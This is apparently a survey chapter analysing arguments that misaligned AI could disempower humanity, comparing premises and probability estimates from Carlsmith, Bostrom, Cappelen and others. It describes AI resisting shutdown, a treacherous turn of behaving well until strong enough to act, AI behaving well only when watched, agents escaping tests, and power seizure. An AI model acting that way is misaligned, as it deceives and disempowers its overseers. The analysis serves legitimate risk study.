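The goal premise weakens the hope for wiser successors but doesn't rule it out. If the pi calculator took over, it would fill the galaxy with computers working out decimals, and people need not be biased towards humans to think this a poor replacement for civilisation. However, the premise is only that people would reject the AI's goals, and people have sometimes rejected good ideas. Someone could therefore accept the premise and still think the AI's future would be better than ours, but they would need to explain why its goals deserved that confidence.

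Control isn't always worth keeping. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from people losing democratic control. He adds that if AIs mattered morally and greatly outnumbered us, it might be fair for them to have more influence than we did. But a duty to share influence with AIs that already exist wouldn't make it wise to create them.

People who think that losing control is itself the catastrophe have two main replies, one of which concerns scale. If people kept the Earth and AIs took the rest of the galaxy, people would lose the use of more than a hundred billion stars. That loss is enormous to anyone who measures humanity's potential by everything it might have done, but minor to someone who cares mostly about how well people live, especially if people would never have left the solar system anyway.

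The other reply is that people who live well under AI rule would have no protection if the rule changed. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one party can dominate another merely by being able to interfere with them at will, even if it never does. The practical danger also grows over time. Suppose a kind AI ruler had a 1% chance in each century of turning against people, perhaps because its goals shifted or a harsher AI replaced it. The chance of good treatment lasting 10,000 years would be about 37%. People have often lived under bad governments, but they could outlive them, overthrow them or leave.

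## How published arguments combine the premises

Few writers defend all seven premises. Some argue for the early ones and rely on the AI's strength to establish the rest, while others reach conclusions much weaker than catastrophe. In the table, "argued" means the author gives reasons for a premise, "assumed" means the author relies on it with little or no defence, "replaced" means the author uses a stronger premise instead, and "absent" means the author doesn't use it.

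The table includes a chapter by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Adam Bales. According to Thorstad, they argue that training could produce AIs with goals people would find undesirable, that such AIs would pursue power, and that developers would struggle to detect them. A dash marks each premise that Thorstad's description leaves out.

| Argument | Goal | Scale | Conflict | Capability | No better deal | Checks | Outcome |
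|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro 2008 | assumed | absent | argued | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Bostrom 2014 | argued | argued | argued | argued | replaced | replaced | argued |
| Carlsmith 2021 | argued | argued | argued | argued | assumed | argued | argued |
| Dung 2024 | argued | argued | argued | argued | replaced | replaced | assumed |
| Carlsmith 2025 | assumed | argued | assumed | argued | argued | replaced | assumed |
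| Yudkowsky and Soares 2025 | argued | argued | argued | argued | argued | replaced | argued |
| Ngo and Bales | argued | argued | – | – | – | argued | – |

Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off and take resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took precautions. This would put the robot in conflict with people, but he didn't claim that it could defeat everyone or endanger humanity. He also assumed that the robot cared only about chess, instead of arguing that developers would produce an AI with a bad goal.

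Bostrom argues that testing would fail as a check because of the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to act against humans. But in his 2014 argument, he no longer considers governments, rivals or bargains as checks once the AI has a decisive strategic advantage.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith mentions that people might end up sharing power with misaligned AIs. He doubts that this would last but doesn't examine it in depth, so he mostly assumes the no-better-deal premise. He restated that argument in 2025, but the 2025 row covers his newer essays about an AI's incentives. In those essays he considers what an AI with long-term goals would choose, so he largely takes its goals as given. He treats checks as one of the things that lower the AI's chance of success.

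Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried. An AI that police or rivals could stop isn't capable in this sense, so his definition replaces the checks premise. It also replaces most of the no-better-deal premise, as Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage does.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain in their online supplement why trade between a superintelligence and people wouldn't last. Their argument hardly depends on this, because the superintelligence they describe is so powerful.

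### One overwhelming premise or several moderate ones

Bostrom, Dung, and Yudkowsky and Soares all rely on an AI that nobody can resist, which keeps their arguments short. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI will gain an overwhelming advantage, and a 60% chance that such an AI would have goals that lead it to use that advantage against people. The chance of a takeover is then 12%, and there is no need to estimate how well courts work or how much people could offer in trade. A critic who mentions courts must first show that the AI would be weak enough for courts to matter.

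But someone who doubts the overwhelming advantage can reject the conclusion without considering anything else.

In his 2021 argument, Carlsmith assumes less capable AI. The systems he describes outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. They also make plans and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. He argues for each later step separately, so readers can change the probability of any step they doubt, though a longer argument also has more steps that could be wrong.

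Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticised the older style of argument in a 2020 podcast interview. He thought it depended on a sudden jump in ability, and that if AI improved gradually, people would see small versions of the dangerous failures before the large ones. He also objected to treating an AI's abilities and goals as if developers added them separately, when in practice the same training shapes both.

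He gave the example of a robot that cleans houses. If developers reward it only for removing dust, it might rip up the sofa cushions to get at the dust inside. People would say that it couldn't clean a house yet, not that it was a brilliant cleaner with bad goals, and the developers would have to improve its goals before they could sell it.

I think this is a good argument about failures that show up in ordinary use, but it is weaker for an AI that behaves well because it knows people are watching. The break-ins of 2026 also suggest that AIs can become skilled before they have good goals, because OpenAI's agents were able hackers before anyone had reliably taught them to stay inside a test.

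In an online discussion in 2020, Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at between 0.1% and 1%. One participant had seen only one lower public estimate, from James Fodor, who had written a series of essays about Bostrom's book in 2018. Fodor objected that Bostrom sometimes uses "intelligence" to mean doing the mental tasks that people can do, and sometimes to mean achieving goals in a wide range of situations. Researchers could plausibly build a machine that surpasses people in the first sense. A machine that surpasses everyone in the second sense is dangerous almost by definition if its goals are bad. Inferring the second kind of intelligence from the first requires the capability premise, which needs its own evidence.

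Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that some people, including Garfinkel, think the case for worrying about AI has shifted over the years. He partly agrees, but thinks the basic idea is still that advanced agents with bad objectives would have reasons to disempower people. He doesn't consider a sudden takeoff essential to that idea.

### Carlsmith's six probabilities

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* assigns a probability to each of its six premises, assuming the earlier ones are true. All six concern what will happen by 2070.

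| Premise | Chance if the earlier premises are true | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AIs that plan and understand power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
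| Some of those in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 20% doubt about incentives comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised tools could do the work instead. On the difficulty of alignment, he thinks it would be very hard to build an AI that would never seek power, but developers only need one that won't seek power in the circumstances it actually meets. He expects ordinary tests to reveal many failures unless the AI deceives people. He also expects smaller incidents long before the trillion-dollar damage, so the premise that damage reaches that scale requires people to have responded badly to earlier warnings.

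Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases of power-seeking that don't fit all six premises. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also had general doubts, because the whole story felt like "a very specific way things could go" and because most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI.

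In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. He didn't say which premises' probabilities he had changed, but a reader today has reason to raise at least the first two. AI agents now hack, persuade and plan far better than they did in 2021, and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to improve them. If the first two probabilities were set to 100%, multiplying his original estimates for the other four would give 9.9%.

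Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked, asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. Soares's total probability was above three-quarters, Tarsney's a few percent, Garfinkel's below 1%, and Thorstad's below one in a million. In 2023, a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, considered the same premises, and their median probability was around 1%.

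Much of this spread comes from multiplying the premises' probabilities. Four premises at 50% each give 6%, while four at 80% each give 41%. The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their figure seriously, but they earned it on questions that were resolved within a few years. Nobody has a record of predicting whether new kinds of agents will disempower humanity.

### When the premises rise and fall together

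Multiplying the probabilities of two premises as if they were independent can give the wrong answer, because the chance that both are true depends on how likely the second is if the first is true.

| Relationship between the premises | Chance of the second if the first is true | Chance that both are true |
|---|---|---|
| They are never true together | 0% | 0% |
| Each makes the other less likely | 20% | 10% |
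| They are independent | 50% | 25% |
| Each makes the other more likely | 80% | 40% |
| They are always true together | 100% | 50% |

With seven premises at 50% each, the answer is below 1% if they are independent and 50% if they always go together.

Premises can be correlated because they share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI progress will be fast. If it is fast, the capability premise and the checks premise each independently have a 90% chance of being true, and if it is slow, each has a 10% chance. Each then has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that both are true is 41%, compared with 25% if they were unrelated. The truth of one premise can also lower the chance of another. If AIs have obviously terrible goals, the goal premise is true, but people are more likely to notice and respond, which makes the checks premise less likely.

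Carlsmith's method allows for dependence between the premises because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true. Such probabilities are hard to estimate. To estimate the chance of full disempowerment, he has to picture a world in which AIs have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite tests, laws and warnings. Someone who pictures today's world instead will probably choose too low a number. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "multiple-stage fallacy".

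Two premises can also depend on the same argument. Thorstad points out that people use instrumental convergence to argue both that alignment is difficult and that misaligned AIs would seek power. The probabilities of both premises should therefore rise or fall with the strength of the convergence argument.

The number of steps also affects the result, since people are often reluctant to give any step a very high probability. If an argument has ten steps and someone gives each a 90% chance, the combined probability is 35%. If they split each step in two and again give each part 90%, it falls to 12%, even though the underlying claims are the same.

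Carlsmith tried to guard against this by rewriting his argument with three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak test, because he was already used to thinking about the six-premise version. Shorter arguments carry the opposite risk, because a single step can contain several unstated conditions that must all hold.

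### Missing steps and missing routes

Leaving out a necessary step makes an estimate too high. Carlsmith's six premises don't include a separate step for whether an AI would do better by cooperating. A reader might accept his 65% estimate for dangerous power-seeking after considering only why AIs would want power. If a good peaceful offer would satisfy half of those AIs, that figure should be about 33%, and the total should be 2.6% instead of 5.1%.

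Leaving out other routes to disaster makes an estimate too low. Carlsmith deliberately excluded catastrophes that don't involve misaligned power-seeking, such as those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. Gradual disempowerment is another route. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a related one, the "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller harms slowly weaken economies and political systems until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. The paper contrasts this with a "decisive" takeover.

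Engineers often analyze several routes to a disaster with a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the disaster and branches back to its possible causes. They multiply the probabilities when every cause is necessary, but when any one cause is enough, they calculate the chance that none of them happens and subtract it from 1. For example, three independent routes to catastrophe with a 5% chance each give a total of 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) applies this method to the ways a self-improving AI could seize control and the actions that could prevent it.

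*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends a similar approach, borrowed from established safety industries. Assessors split a scenario into steps, estimate each one, record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, and study how the steps affect one another. This lets other people see where the numbers came from, though it doesn't make the numbers accurate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that work on catastrophic AI risk usually describes uncertainty with stories and scenarios instead of explicit probabilities. It concludes that this makes the work hard to use for deciding which protections to prioritize or how much risk to accept.

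### Which premise would have to fail for people to survive?

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They reduce the case for catastrophe to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways for one of these to be false:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles prevent anyone from building AIs that powerful.
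- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: powerful AIs exist, but their goals stop them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably find and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

With either kind of plateau, nobody would build an AI strong enough to satisfy the capability premise. Alignment would make the goal premise false. If the AIs were content to live alongside people, it might instead make the scale or no-better-deal premise false. Oversight would make the checks premise false.

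Cappelen and colleagues think this makes the risk harder to dismiss, because each of these stories has problems. A ban needs every country to give up something valuable. Oversight has to work for the thousands of years they have in mind, and small risks add up over that time. If the chance of failure were 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through 3,000 years without one would be only about 5%.

That calculation assumes the risk stays the same every century. If it were 5% in the first century and halved every century after, the total would stay below 10%. Cappelen and colleagues consider the hope that AI could help people make AI safer, but reply that danger will sometimes grow faster than safety, and that one such period could be enough for a catastrophe.

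One critic objected that conflicting goals needn't lead to destruction, since countries with conflicting goals usually coexist. Cappelen and colleagues reply that peace between countries relies on deterrence, which requires roughly comparable power. They add that AIs would have more reason to seek power if people constantly deleted them, replaced them and took the products of their work. Their reply therefore depends on both how strong the AIs are and how people treat them.

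### Putting numbers on survival

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They work through the estimates of several imaginary people in a table whose first four columns give the chance that each story succeeds.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
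|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They also consider someone who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance. They say this person's estimate of destruction should be between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32% (0.75⁴).

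"AI Survival Stories" concludes that the risk is significant, perhaps at least 5%. Someone who is 80% confident in a plateau still needs to be 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the risk down to 5%. This is a useful challenge to anyone who calls the risk negligible, but less so to someone who accepts a risk of a few percent, because that person needn't be confident in any one story. The moderate optimist gives each of the four survival stories only even odds and still puts humanity's chance of survival at 94%.

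The result of giving each story a 50% chance depends on how many stories there are, so this choice is less neutral than it may look. Adding a fifth story at 50% would lower the moderate optimist's risk to about 3%. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that someone with no reason to favour any possibility should put the risk higher than it first appears, because of how the layers of protection relate to one another. He adds that people don't know all the possible futures, which affects any such estimate.

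The stories can also lead to opposite recommendations. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans the research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the device and destroys humanity. They advise preparing to push for a ban when an accident happens, not causing accidents or generally allowing them. It is doubtful that this would work. The break-ins of 2026 led to investigations, pauses and a promised regulator, but not a ban, though they did far less damage than the imagined accident would have.

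### A lower bound and an upper bound

In a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, Dung argues that listing the steps to a disaster gives a lower bound on its probability, because the list will miss some routes to disaster. Listing the ways to survive gives an upper bound, because that list will also be incomplete. He recommends using both methods.

His example of a missing survival story is a world with many superhuman AIs, none strong enough to defeat the others, where some are misaligned and beyond human control. People survive without a plateau, without alignment and without much human oversight. Cappelen and colleagues agree to add this as a fifth story. They suggest that if half of the AIs were aligned and all of them bargained peacefully, people might keep about half of the world's resources. A cautious person would prefer that to an even chance of keeping everything or nothing. But the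 misaligned AIs might fight instead, or might be stronger because their developers hadn't spent anything on safety.

They doubt that their list leaves out much. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a better party. The friend could have some other reason, but probably won't. I think the comparison is too generous, because we can judge a friend's likely reasons from experience, which we don't have with the arrival of superhuman AI.

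Dung also proposes a test. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, they have made a mistake. Suppose a person accepts Carlsmith's revised estimate of more than 10% by 2070, and gives each of the four survival stories a 50% chance, which implies a risk of 6.25% over thousands of years. These estimates look inconsistent, but they may not be, because Carlsmith counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe, while Cappelen and colleagues count people as surviving if AIs hold political control but leave them free to run their own lives. The test therefore works only if both estimates use the same definition of catastrophe. The lower bound must also come from an argument with no missing step, since a person who forgot to ask whether the AIs would accept a deal could easily have set it too high.
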